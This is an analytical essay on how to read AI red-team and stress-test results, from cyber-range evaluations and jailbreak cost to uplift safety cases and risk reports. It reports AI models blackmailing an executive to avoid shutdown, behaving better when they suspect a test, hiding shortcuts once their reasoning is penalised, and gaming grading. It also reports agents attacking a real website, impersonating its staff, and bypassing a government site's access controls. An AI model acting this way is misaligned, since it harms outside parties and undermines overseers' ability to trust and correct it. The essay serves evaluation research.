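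With 12 successes in 12 runs, we can be 95 percent confident that GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate under the same conditions is at least 78 percent. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that its runs took a median of 15.4 hours and cost a median of $168. The older GPT-6 Astra took nearly three times as long and cost about two and a half times as much. The five hours in the headline was the time of the fastest of the 12 runs. Some news stories compared it with the five months people had spent on the range, but *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) points out that people spent those months building the range.

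The conditions helped the models in some ways and hindered them in others.

| Condition | Effect on the model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off | Raises it, compared with the public version |
| Automated defences, but no security team | Raises it |
| Extra access to internal systems at the start, because of a set-up mistake | Raises it |
| No internet access | Probably lowers it |
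| No cloud systems or real users | Unclear: fewer ways in, but less to search |

Because of the set-up mistake, the models started roughly where an attacker would be after getting inside the network, though they had no passwords. Real attackers often get that far, so the result is still informative, but it doesn't show that the models could have broken in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately.

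AISI wants people to read the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". They are a floor for the models' abilities, since the models might do more with more help, but not for their success rate against real companies, which could be much lower than 100 percent where a security team is watching.

The missing internet access is likely to be a recurring problem. The AI Security Institute (AISI) used to give agents internet access in cyber tests because attackers have it, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). In August 2026, AISI reported that some agents had used this access to act against real people. It paused its riskiest tests and resumed most of its work only after tightening control of internet access and adding live monitoring. Giving models everything an attacker has becomes more dangerous as they become more capable, so future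 tests may understate what the strongest models can do.

### When a weak test makes a model look safe

Under-elicitation means giving a model too little help to show what it can do. The resulting low score looks the same as that of a model that lacks the ability. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on Zero Energy may be an example, since AISI notes that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. Even 12 failures in a row would be compatible with a success rate of up to 22 percent.

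A model can also fail before it reaches the part of the test that matters. Mythos Preview didn't finish Cooling Tower, AISI's range for attacks on industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary office network. AISI therefore warns against concluding from this result that the model is bad at attacking industrial systems.

The best evidence on token budgets comes from The Last Ones, where AISI tested several models.

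| Model | Token budget | Average steps completed, of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 million | 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 million | 9.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 22 |

Giving Opus 4.6 ten times as many tokens let it complete about six more steps, which equals Mythos Preview's lead over it at the same budget. If an evaluator had given Mythos Preview a tenth as many tokens as Opus 4.6, it might have looked no better. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that a tenfold increase in tokens raised performance by up to 59 percent and required no technical skill from the operator. Scores showed no sign of levelling off, so even the results at 100 million tokens aren't upper limits.

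The evidence on scaffolds is more mixed. Having gpt-oss choose among several next steps made little difference, but Wallace and colleagues cite earlier work in which a scaffold that gave parts of the task to subagents improved performance. How much any kind of help raises a score depends on what was limiting the model. Removing refusals raised gpt-oss's score on one biology test from zero to above the expert baseline but did not improve its hacking.

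Evaluators should read the failed attempts. Suppose a model succeeds in 20 of 100 attempts, and 50 of the 80 failures happen because a tool times out. Fixing the tool could raise the success rate to as much as 70 percent. If the evaluators instead find that the model understood its tools but didn't know what to do next, the low score is much better evidence that it lacks the ability.

The safety and security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission says is relevant only to the few companies whose models pose systemic risk, covers under-elicitation. Companies that sign it agree to minimise the risk of under-elicitation and to at least match the elicitation that the relevant misusers could manage. This is a sensible minimum, but the strength of the test then depends on the company's threat model. A company that worries only about lone novices could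 stop at simple prompts, while one that worries about criminal gangs would have to include good scaffolds and large budgets. A company that underestimates the likely misusers can follow the rule and still miss a dangerous ability.

### Ability and inclination

In all these tests, someone told the model to attack, so the results are evidence of its ability to attack, not of whether it would do so unprompted. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) uses the word "propensity" for a model's inclination to attempt something. A model might have either ability or propensity without the other. For example, it might try to prevent its own shutdown without knowing how.

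Helping a model makes a test of its ability more informative. If an evaluator pushes it as hard as possible towards an attack and it still fails, that is good evidence that it can't carry out the attack. But similar pressure can ruin a test of the model's inclination to misbehave, because the pressure alone may explain any misconduct.

Evaluators usually test inclination by staging a scenario in which misconduct would be useful. The best-known example is a set of experiments that Anthropic published in June 2025, using 16 models from several companies. An AI model managing email for an invented company learned from the messages that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut the model down. The share of runs in which the model blackmailed the executive was 96 percent for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80 percent for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, and 79 percent for DeepSeek-R1,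 all of which are now old models.

Anthropic didn't present these figures as a forecast. In passages reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), the company said that models from every provider it tested showed at least some willingness to do such things, but that it knew of no case of this in real use.

In another version of the experiment, Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 to first consider whether it was in a test. The model blackmailed the executive in 55.1 percent of runs where it stated the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of runs where it stated it was being tested. This suggests a model that recognises a staged scenario may look better behaved than it is.

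This isn't proof, though, because Anthropic didn't decide which runs the model would call real. A model inclined towards blackmail in a given run might also be more likely to treat the situation as real. Both figures are well below 96 percent, so just asking the question seems to have changed the model's behaviour. The evidence would be stronger if the evaluators themselves varied a detail that makes the scenario look like a test, as in the experiment in which one added line made Claude Fable 5.2 cheat much less.

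### The dispute over staged scenarios

Summerfield and colleagues, who work at AISI, compare such experiments with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. Researchers were thrilled when a chimpanzee named Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird". The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded and counted the signs his own chimpanzee, Nim, made, and found that the trainers had been prompting him without realising it.

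Summerfield and colleagues argue that the designers of the blackmail scenario similarly prompted the models with a story that closed off other ways to reach the goal and put the model under strong pressure. Blackmail in such a story shows that a model can blackmail someone, but it tells us little about how often models would do so in less contrived circumstances. They compare the model to an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without showing how he behaves offstage.

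They also think a sinister story can make an ordinary result look alarming. In some experiments, researchers tell a model both to finish its work at all costs and to shut itself down, and it sometimes doesn't shut down. As a control, they propose giving a model equally contradictory instructions about which dessert to recommend. If its dessert recommendations were as inconsistent as its shutdown behaviour, the shutdown experiments would show only that contradictory instructions produce inconsistent behaviour.

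Summerfield and colleagues also object to loose success criteria. In one study of models playing chess against a strong program, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board position in 74 percent of games. They accept that this was cheating, but the study's definition of a hack also covered unexpected moves, which might just have been bad ones.

Anthropic had already acknowledged that it deliberately left the models few options and that real jobs would offer more. It also had a partial answer to the charge that the models were just following instructions. If they were, they should have stopped blackmailing when explicitly told not to do such things, but they only did it less often.

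Anthropic's experiments support the claim that models from several companies would choose blackmail under pressure without being asked to. That was worth knowing before anyone gave such models unsupervised access to company email. But Summerfield and colleagues are right that the percentages can't be used to estimate how common blackmail would be. Designers can make a scenario produce almost any rate, because they decide how many other options to leave open. They could learn more by adding those options back one at a time, as with an attacker's affordances, and recording how quickly the rate falls.

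### Two tests of Gemini 4 Argon

Google tested its Gemini 4 Argon model for misconduct before releasing it. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report that the model didn't sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. The sabotage result is reassuring only if the tests would have caught a model that does sabotage monitoring. Checking this requires a positive control, which means running the same tests on a model known to do so.

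Google also described a mistake that shows why it is risky to judge a model's inclinations by what it writes. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61 percent, while the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. An evaluator who read only the reasoning would have thought the model had become more honest.

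A month later, the research company Trajectory Labs put Argon under much more pressure. According to IT之家's *谷歌Gemini 4 Argon安全测试失控* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company's researchers told a group of agents never to stop or give up, then asked them for the official answers to mathematics problems that didn't exist. About 40 agents began probing the real website of Epoch AI, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark. In three hours they made 36,411 requests and sent 487 messages, impersonating Epoch AI's staff in some of them. When the researchers moved the test to a copy of the website, some agents noticed and went looking for the real one.

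This is hard to dismiss as acting, since the website was real and some agents chose it over the copy. The objection about instructions is stronger. Nobody told the agents to attack, but the researchers gave them an impossible task and forbade them to give up. The result is good evidence that Argon may break into systems when the only alternative is to disobey an order to keep trying. That is a realistic worry, because impatient users do write such orders. The result doesn't show how often Argon would do this, partly because the agents shared methods through an improvised message board, so 40 agents misbehaving together is closer to one observation than to 40.

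Google's clean result and the attacks on Epoch AI can both be accurate. The tests differed in what they tempted the model to do and in how hard they pushed it, and a model that doesn't tamper with its monitoring might still attack a stranger's website. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers cheating and overreach separately from misuse, which at least separates evidence of what a model is inclined to do from evidence of what it can do.

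### Which sentence each result supports

Each of these results supports a fairly specific sentence, and it is easy to write a broader one by leaving out a condition.

| Test | Supported | Not supported |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, biology | OpenAI's own training could not raise the model clearly above o3 | Nobody could make gpt-oss more dangerous than o3 |
| Mythos Preview on The Last Ones | With 100 million tokens and nobody defending, it can take over a weak network | It takes over 30 percent of company networks |
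| GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy | Without its cyber safeguards, it can reliably take over a hardened network from a foothold inside, if no security team responds | Anyone with the public version can break into a company |
| GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy | It failed with the help AISI gave it | It can't do it |
| Anthropic's blackmail scenario | Several companies' 2025 models often chose blackmail when the story left them few other options | AI assistants usually blackmail people who threaten to replace them |
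| Google's tests of Argon | It didn't sabotage monitoring in the situations Google staged | It would never sabotage monitoring |
| Trajectory Labs' test of Argon | Agents told never to give up on an impossible task attacked a real website | Argon agents attack websites in ordinary use |

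## Estimating real-world risk from a stress test

Breaking a safeguard gives an evaluator only one of the numbers needed to estimate expected harm. The evaluator also needs to know how many people would attempt the harmful act in a year, how often the model would give them an ability they couldn't have got elsewhere, and how many of them would carry out the act. In this invented example, each share applies only to the people left after the row above.

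| Step | Break stays private | Someone publishes it |
|---|---|---|
| People who would try in a year | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share who could reproduce the break | 2% | 60% |
| Share to whom the model gives an ability they would otherwise lack | 10% | 10% |
| Share who carry the act through | 1% | 1% |
| Expected extra events a year | 0.02 | 0.6 |

The first column gives one event every 50 years and the second gives one every 20 months, although the model and the red team's result are the same in both.

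If there is a 10 percent chance that someone publishes the break at the start of the year, the expected number of events is 0.078, and more than three-quarters of that comes from publication. If the company fixed the flaw within a month of publication, the total would fall to about 0.025. It is therefore more useful for the company to find out how fast it can respond than whether the 2 percent should be 3 percent.

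Publication probably changes the later shares too. The 580 people who can reproduce the break only after publication lack the unusual ability of the 20 who could do it without help. If only 0.2 percent of these newcomers would carry the act through, the estimate in the second column falls from 0.6 events a year to 0.14. But the model may also help the newcomers more, because they start out knowing less.

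Errors in the four inputs combine into a larger error in the result. Suppose each input could be too high or too low by a factor of three (a 95 percent range) and the errors are independent. The first column's result could then be off by a factor of nine in either direction, from 0.002 to 0.18. Its average is also higher than the central estimate, at about 0.037 if the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, because tripling a number adds more than dividing it by three takes away. A company that would accept one event in five years can still use this result because the whole range is below its limit, but a company that would accept only one in 100 years can't tell whether its risk is above or below its limit.

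### A safety case that starts from red-team hours

A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated level in a particular setting. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for an imaginary company whose AI assistant could help novices cause large-scale harm without safeguards. In the paper, a novice has little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt counts only if it takes more than two weeks.

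Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents what such a person would need to ask. Red-teamers then try to get answers, and the company records how many requests each red-teamer has gotten answered after each hour of work. It grades each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as an answer from the model without safeguards. Whenever the company would have closed a red-teamer's account, it lets them continue but adds to their hours the time that a separate team needed to get a new account. The result is a curve for each red-teamer that relates effort to answers obtained.

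The next step is to turn effort into risk. Clymer and colleagues calculate the expected harm in a year as

*aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*,

where *a* is the number of attempts, *D* the damage from a successful one, *f*(*t*) the distribution of the time people are willing to spend, and *p*(*t*) the chance that someone who spends time *t* succeeds. The company estimates this once for a world without the assistant and once for a world with the safeguarded assistant. The difference is the harm the assistant adds, which they call uplift.

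The red team's result enters through *p*(*t*). Suppose a novice makes *Q* requests a day, so that *r* requests take *r*/*Q* days without safeguards, and getting past the safeguards for those requests takes another *E*(*r*) days. The novice then reaches the same chance of success, but later:

*p*safeguarded(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*unsafeguarded(*r*/*Q*).

In an invented example, attackers make ten attempts a year. An attacker who gets 60 answers has a 5 percent chance of success, and one who gets fewer has none. At one request a day, getting 60 answers takes 60 days without safeguards, and the red team's curve suggests that the safeguards add another 90 days.

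| | No assistant | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days needed | 300 | 60 | 150 |
| Share of attempts that last that long | 2% | 40% | 10% |
| Expected successes a year | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.05 |

The assistant adds 0.19 successes a year without safeguards and 0.04 with them. The safeguards therefore remove nearly 80 percent of the added risk even though the red team got through all of them, and a report that described them only as "broken" would omit that reduction.

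The imaginary company also keeps testing after release and promises to correct any dangerous deployment within a month. To see whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly made the safeguards useless. With their example numbers, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, because people who start an attempt after the jailbreak appears still need time to finish it.

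### Where the safety case could go wrong

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind their uplift model. They say that some are false, but that a company can compensate by choosing sufficiently cautious numbers. Compensating is easier for some assumptions than for others.

They assume that the assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes, and not by changing how many people try, how long they persist or how much damage they do. But a novice who makes visible progress every day will probably keep going longer than one who is stuck. If the share who last 150 days in the invented case is 20 percent instead of 10, the added risk more than doubles, from 0.04 to 0.09, and the red team could not have detected the difference.

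The simulation likewise assumes that a new jailbreak doesn't change the number of attempts, but news of one might well attract people who wouldn't otherwise have tried. It also assumes that attempts are independent. Correlation alone wouldn't change the expected number of successes, but people who share what they learn would raise everyone's chance of success.

Another assumption is that novices send the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards. Real attackers can look up whatever the assistant refuses most persistently and try to get only the rest from it, so they might need less time than the model predicts. The test partly allows for this by letting red-teamers take the requests in any order, so they can start with the easy ones.

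The three-month lag also leaves the company only two months to notice the jailbreak if it needs a month to respond. Two months may not be enough, judging by a different kind of failure. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not learn until August or September about three incidents from June in which its own agents had misbehaved. A jailbreak that a few people keep to themselves could be harder to spot than an agent on the company's own servers.

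Clymer and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They call the uplift model a toy with highly uncertain parameters, describe the one-month deadline as arbitrary, and say that the method doesn't suit harms that need only a few requests or a few days. Several premises rest only on expert assessment. The case also covers only novices, so its result is not an estimate of the risk from states or professional criminals.

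Two related papers from December 2025 apply a similar method to crime for profit. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates expected annual loss by multiplying the number of attackers, the attacks each one launches in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage a successful attack does. It calculates this loss first for attackers who make little or no use of AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes the general procedure. Experts judge how much a given benchmark score should raise each factor, and a computer draws thousands of samples from their answers.

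Modest increases in several factors can multiply into a large increase in expected loss. If 100 gangs each attack 20 companies a year, succeed 2 percent of the time and do $500,000 of damage per success, the expected loss is $20 million. If AI lets each gang attack 30 companies, succeed 3 percent of the time and choose victims that lose $750,000 each, the loss rises to $67.5 million. A red team that measured only the success rate would have found one of the three increases. The method's weak point is converting a benchmark score into a real success rate. The thousands of samples show how much the experts disagree, but they can't reveal an error that all the experts share.

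### How many try and how many get through

Companies that run models catch some of the people who misuse them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including scams, cyber operations and biological misuse. Five of the case studies involve biological research that could have helped someone develop a weapon, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. That count is not an estimate of how many people try to use AI for this purpose, because it leaves out everyone Anthropic missed and everyone who used another company's model, and some of the researchers may have meant no harm.

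A company can estimate how many fraud crews it missed by comparing the results of two detection methods, much as ecologists estimate fish populations by catching some fish twice. Suppose a classifier finds 40 crews, investigators who follow outside tips find 30, and 12 crews are on both lists. The classifier caught 12 of the investigators' 30 crews, or 40 percent. If it also caught 40 percent of all crews, there are about 100 in total. The true number is probably higher, because a crew that hides well from one method is likely to hide well from the other.

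Bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws, provide evidence about how many people could reproduce a break. Clymer and colleagues suggest using one to continue red-teaming after release. Their hypothetical company also buys jailbreaks on black markets when the price falls to what a novice might pay, and that price is useful evidence too. In July 2026, FAR.AI estimated that a universal jailbreak for the two strongest models it tested would cost at least $14,000. That minimum is less than half of the $30,000 the novice might pay.

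An unclaimed bounty is harder to interpret, because it could mean that nobody found a jailbreak or that somebody found one and sold it elsewhere for more. The company should record how many people took part and for how long. It could also enter a deliberately weakened model in the programme and see how soon anyone reports a jailbreak.

### Trials with novices

The best way to find out what a model adds is a randomised trial, in which chance decides who may use the model and who gets only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices attempted a series of tasks that together resembled potentially dangerous laboratory work. Four of the 77 (5.2 percent) with access to language models completed the core tasks, compared with five of the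 76 (6.6 percent) who had only the internet.

This result gives no evidence that the models helped, and only weak evidence that they didn't. With so few successes, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 9 percentage points worse to 6 points better, and 6 points would nearly double the internet group's rate. The group with models did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. In a pooled analysis, their estimated success on a typical task was 1.4 times the internet group's, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

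Models helped much more with work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with language models were about four times as accurate as novices without them. The groups were small, with ten people without a scientific background who answered written questions over two months, and 47 with scientific training and some programming experience who mostly did one long task each. In Anthropic's trials, people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. In 2025, those who used Claude Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet.

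The fourfold increase does not belong in the chain from break to harm, because answering questions about laboratory work is much easier than doing it. The laboratory trial's result fits the chain better. Its upper limit of 6 percentage points is below the 10 percent in the invented example, so if that limit applied, the expected number of events would be at least 40 percent lower.

But the models in that trial are well over a year old, and the participants were volunteers with a deadline, whereas an attacker can keep practising. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as writing in October 2026 that the company had seen "concerning results in bio uplift trials". Repeating the laboratory trial with each generation of models would show whether the advantage they give on written tasks now extends to laboratory work.

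No trial can measure how many people would carry the act through. Analysts have to rely on history, which can rule out high estimates much sooner than it can confirm low ones. If the true rate were 0.6 events a year, there would be only a 5 percent chance of seeing none in five years. At 0.02 a year, 30 years without an event would be more likely than not, but that record would also be compatible with a rate five times higher.

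### Counting incidents

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its agents did something their developers hadn't authorised. According to Forlini, most dated from May or June, and in one, an agent got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital data. These cases are evidence of what models are inclined to do and how well companies contain them, but they are almost no evidence of how many people would misuse a model on purpose.

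The count of nineteen also depends on how hard OpenAI looked, so it is not a rate. *AI: Frontier AI 'Incidents' go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026) relays an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases from various sources in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions. Such lists could grow from one year to the next because of worse behaviour, wider use or better searching.

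Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) is more useful because it gives the number of transcripts searched. It covers incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems during hacking tests. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model might have had internet access, and found three incidents. It later found a fourth in transcripts that this search had left out. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

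The rate was one incident in 47,000 transcripts in the first search and one in 120 million in the last. The first rate is the better guide to what happens when a model is told to hack and can reach the internet, since most of the 481 million transcripts in the last search presumably gave the model no such opportunity. But even the first rate is uncertain, because all four incidents happened in tests by one outside partner whose set-up was wrong, which makes them closer to one accident than to four separate ones.

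### How far to discount an unlikely attacker

Evaluators who want a realistic estimate usually discount a red team's success because few real attackers have everything the testers had. If a successful attack needed five affordances, and each was independently available to 20 percent of attackers, only about one attacker in 3,000 would have all five. But an evaluator who, to be safe, sets each of the four inputs in the opening example three times too high gets an estimate 81 times too high. Clymer and colleagues worry that companies will stop listening to evaluators who do this.

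However, affordances aren't independent, because a group with money can buy time, accounts and skill together. Suppose that 5 percent of attackers belong to well-funded groups, and that each group has a 90 percent chance of having any given affordance. Each affordance can still be available to 20 percent of all attackers, but about 3 percent now have all five, roughly 90 times as many as if the affordances were independent.

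AI is also giving ordinary attackers some of the red team's advantages. Attempts, programming skill, and trial and error used to require people, but attackers can increasingly buy them as computing time. GPT-6.2 Astra, running without its cyber safeguards, took over AISI's hardest simulated network at a median cost of $168 per run. If an attack costs $100,000 today, the price halves every four months, and the criminals of concern would pay up to $5,000, they could afford it in about 17 months. A company that plans to offer its model for two years shouldn't treat the risk of such an attack as zero.

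Other affordances won't become easier to get in the same way. Account bans and the secrecy of a filter's verdicts remain useful for as long as the company maintains them. Laboratory equipment and practice with it also remain scarce. So it makes sense to discount the stress-test result heavily when real attackers lack something the company controls and checks, and to put an expiry date on the discount when they lack only labour. Open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months in hacking, which suggests a fairly early date for anything that requires only a capable model without refusals.

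### Attackers' patience and the Binance theft

An attacker's patience is among the easiest things to misjudge, because tests last only days or weeks. On 29 October 2026, thieves took $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, but North Korea denies the accusation. The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026) gives Binance's timeline of events.

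| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| June | A developer on the team that handles the exchange's wallets downloaded a tool that the hackers had tampered with. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the passwords, but the hackers had learned who was on the team |
| September | A second engineer, who was looking for a new job, downloaded malicious code after interviews with an invented company |
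| 20 October | The hackers used that engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' systems |
| 29 October | They emptied five wallets of one currency in four minutes and kept taking others for nearly four hours |

In June, the hackers did not yet have the combination of an employee's computer, a colleague's credentials and the company's own AI tool. They acquired these one after another, and each made the next easier to get. Multiplying the separate probabilities ignores this and can make such a combination look almost impossible. An evaluator who had proposed a test attacker with all three would probably have been told that nobody has that much access.

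The June breach also shows how incident statistics can mislead. Binance says it detected and prevented 57 suspected North Korean threats in 2026. A breach that the company discovers and cleans up looks like a successful defence, but this one had already given the hackers information they needed. Testers can make the same mistake with a safeguard test if they count every blocked conversation as a failure for the attacker and ignore what the attacker learned from it.

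Five months of work was a reasonable investment for the thieves. Paying twenty people $10,000 a month each for that long would have cost $1 million, while even a 1 percent chance of stealing $3 billion is worth $30 million. The thieves who took more than $280 million from another cryptocurrency platform, Drift, also prepared for about six months, according to The Record, and began by approaching its staff at conferences. A red team with one week can't imitate months of preparation.

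Both thefts show that some attackers are far more patient than most, and that these few can cause most of the damage. Estimating patience from the many attackers who quit early will therefore underestimate the loss. The thefts don't show that attackers are usually patient, because both involve suspected state hackers and enormous sums, and a group that gave up after three months would have left little to report. Clymer and colleagues have a different attacker in mind, a novice working alone with no prospect of stealing billions.

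### Which premise carries a low-risk conclusion

It matters whether a conclusion that risk is low rests on a lack of ability, a lack of inclination or effective safeguards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight main claims in support of the conclusion that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour their makers didn't intend. The first is that the models probably don't have strong hidden capabilities. Another is that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely to have escaped notice. If it had escaped notice, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

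Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and much less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

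The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues say its feedback didn't change their conclusions.

Two people who agree about today's risk can still disagree enormously about next year's. In this invented example, the risk of a catastrophe is the product of three probabilities.

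| | Company | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| The model is misaligned | 2% | 20% |
| It is capable of causing a catastrophe | 10% | 0.1% |
| The safeguards fail to stop it | 5% | 50% |
| Risk | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Risk if a new model's capability rises to 50% | 0.05% | 5% |

If the company and the reviewer reported only their shared estimate of 0.01 percent, nobody would see that they disagree. Once a more capable model arrives, the reviewer's estimate is 100 times the company's.

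Thousands of hours of failed red-team attacks support the claim that safeguards work, but they add little to a conclusion that depends on the model being unable to do much harm. Checking that conclusion requires a test with strong elicitation, which the company has to repeat whenever the model improves. If the conclusion depends on the safeguards instead, the company has to retest whenever attackers improve, even if the model stays the same.

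The assumption that a model has limited abilities can quickly become outdated. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, covers the danger that AI speeds up AI research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days after the review was published, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, basing this judgement on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

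## Writing and reading the report

If an evaluator publishes only a success rate, readers have to guess what it means. Someone who hears that experts broke a chatbot's safeguards 38 percent of the time might think the figure measures what criminals can do, how much the safeguards withstand, or how much fraud to expect. Evaluators can prevent most of this confusion by choosing the right verb and putting the evidence next to the claim.

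### Wording the three kinds of claim

The sentences in this table are about the invented test of scam messages, in the version where the testers achieved 2 of their 60 goals in three days, then received the safeguard policy and achieved 21 more.

| Claim | Model sentence | Evidence to print beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Given the safeguard policy and up to 200 attempts, a professional can get this chatbot to write a convincing investment scam. | One success that somebody has reproduced and read; what counted as success; the advantages that this attack used; the chatbot's version |
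| Stress test | Under 200 attempts per goal by four professionals whom nobody could ban, the safeguards held for 37 goals and broke for 23. | The affordance record; attempts and hours; the judge's error rates; how often the same team breaks chatbots known to be weak |
| Forecast | We expect 15 to 40 crews a month to get scams from the chatbot until March, because we catch about 15 and think we miss up to 60 percent. | The source of each estimate; the range; something that people can count later to check the forecast |

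The first two model sentences begin with the conditions because anyone who shortens a sentence will probably cut its end. A forecast needs something countable so that people can find out if it was wrong. The company can't count the crews it misses, so it should also forecast the number it will catch.

Words such as "safe", "robust" and "validated" don't belong in any of the three sentences, because a reader can't tell from them what load or attacker the system was tested against. Officials said that Millennium Challenge had validated their concepts. That claim would have been much harder to make if they had also written that they had ordered the enemy to lose.

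### How the Federal Reserve labels its stress test

The US Federal Reserve has more practice than AI companies at publishing results that people could mistake for predictions. Every year it calculates how large banks would fare in a hypothetical recession. In the scenario it published in February 2026, unemployment rises to 10 percent, house prices fall by about 30 percent and commercial property prices fall by 39 percent (Federal Reserve, 2026). In the paragraph that introduces the test, the Fed warns that the scenarios "are not forecasts". It published this warning before any bank had a result, so nobody could suspect it of adding the warning to excuse one.

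The June results showed that the 32 banks would together lose nearly $708 billion, and that their combined capital ratio (roughly, shareholders' money as a share of assets weighted by risk) would fall from 12.8 to 11.2 percent, well above the 4.5 percent minimum. In a note under the main table of its report, the Federal Reserve repeats that the estimates are hypothetical and assume an outcome "more adverse than expected".

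*Smoothing the Stress Test* (Levy Economics Institute, 2026) describes the published rule the Fed uses to turn such results into capital requirements. Each bank must hold a stress capital buffer on top of the minimum. The buffer equals the largest fall in the bank's capital ratio during the test plus four quarters of dividends, with a floor of 2.5 percent. If a bank's ratio falls by 2.4 points and its dividends come to 0.5 points, it needs a buffer of 2.9 percent. If the ratio falls by only 1.2 points and dividends are the same, the sum is 1.7 percent, so the bank must hold 2.5 percent.

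The Fed decides how bad a recession banks should be able to survive, and the test shows how much capital that takes, so this rule never uses the probability of the recession. An AI company could set a similar rule before a red-team exercise starts, for example that it will delay the release if testers achieve more than five goals within 12 attempts each. It could also copy the floor by keeping its account monitoring running even if the testers achieve nothing.

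A stress test can be well labeled and still be a poor test. The Levy Economics Institute objects that the Federal Reserve's scenario always has interest rates falling in a recession. The test counts the income that banks earn from high rates but not all the losses that high rates cause on the bonds they hold, so a recession in which rates stayed high could do more damage than the results suggest. The Fed's press office also described the results less carefully than its economists did. It wrote in the headline of the June announcement that the test "confirms that large banks are well positioned to weather a severe recession", where "this severe recession" would have been more accurate.

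Journalists went further, with the web title of *US Banks Ace Fed's 2026 Stress Test* (Daly, 2026) calling the exercise a "Worst-Case Simulation". The 2025 scenario was more severe in at least one respect, because the economy shrank by 7.8 percent, compared with 4.6 percent in the 2026 scenario, though share prices fell further in the 2026 scenario.

Vigna (2026), in *Stress testing the stress tests*, asks whether a test that every bank passes is stressful enough. Even when every bank passes, the size of each bank's fall distinguishes it from the others, and the buffer depends on that size. Comparing falls from year to year is harder. The drop in the combined fall from 2.8 points in 2024 to 1.6 in 2026 isn't necessarily progress, because the Fed changes the scenario every year, tested ten more banks in 2026 than in 2025, and attributes part of the improvement to higher projected interest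 income. AI companies have the same problem when they compare this year's red-team hours with last year's.

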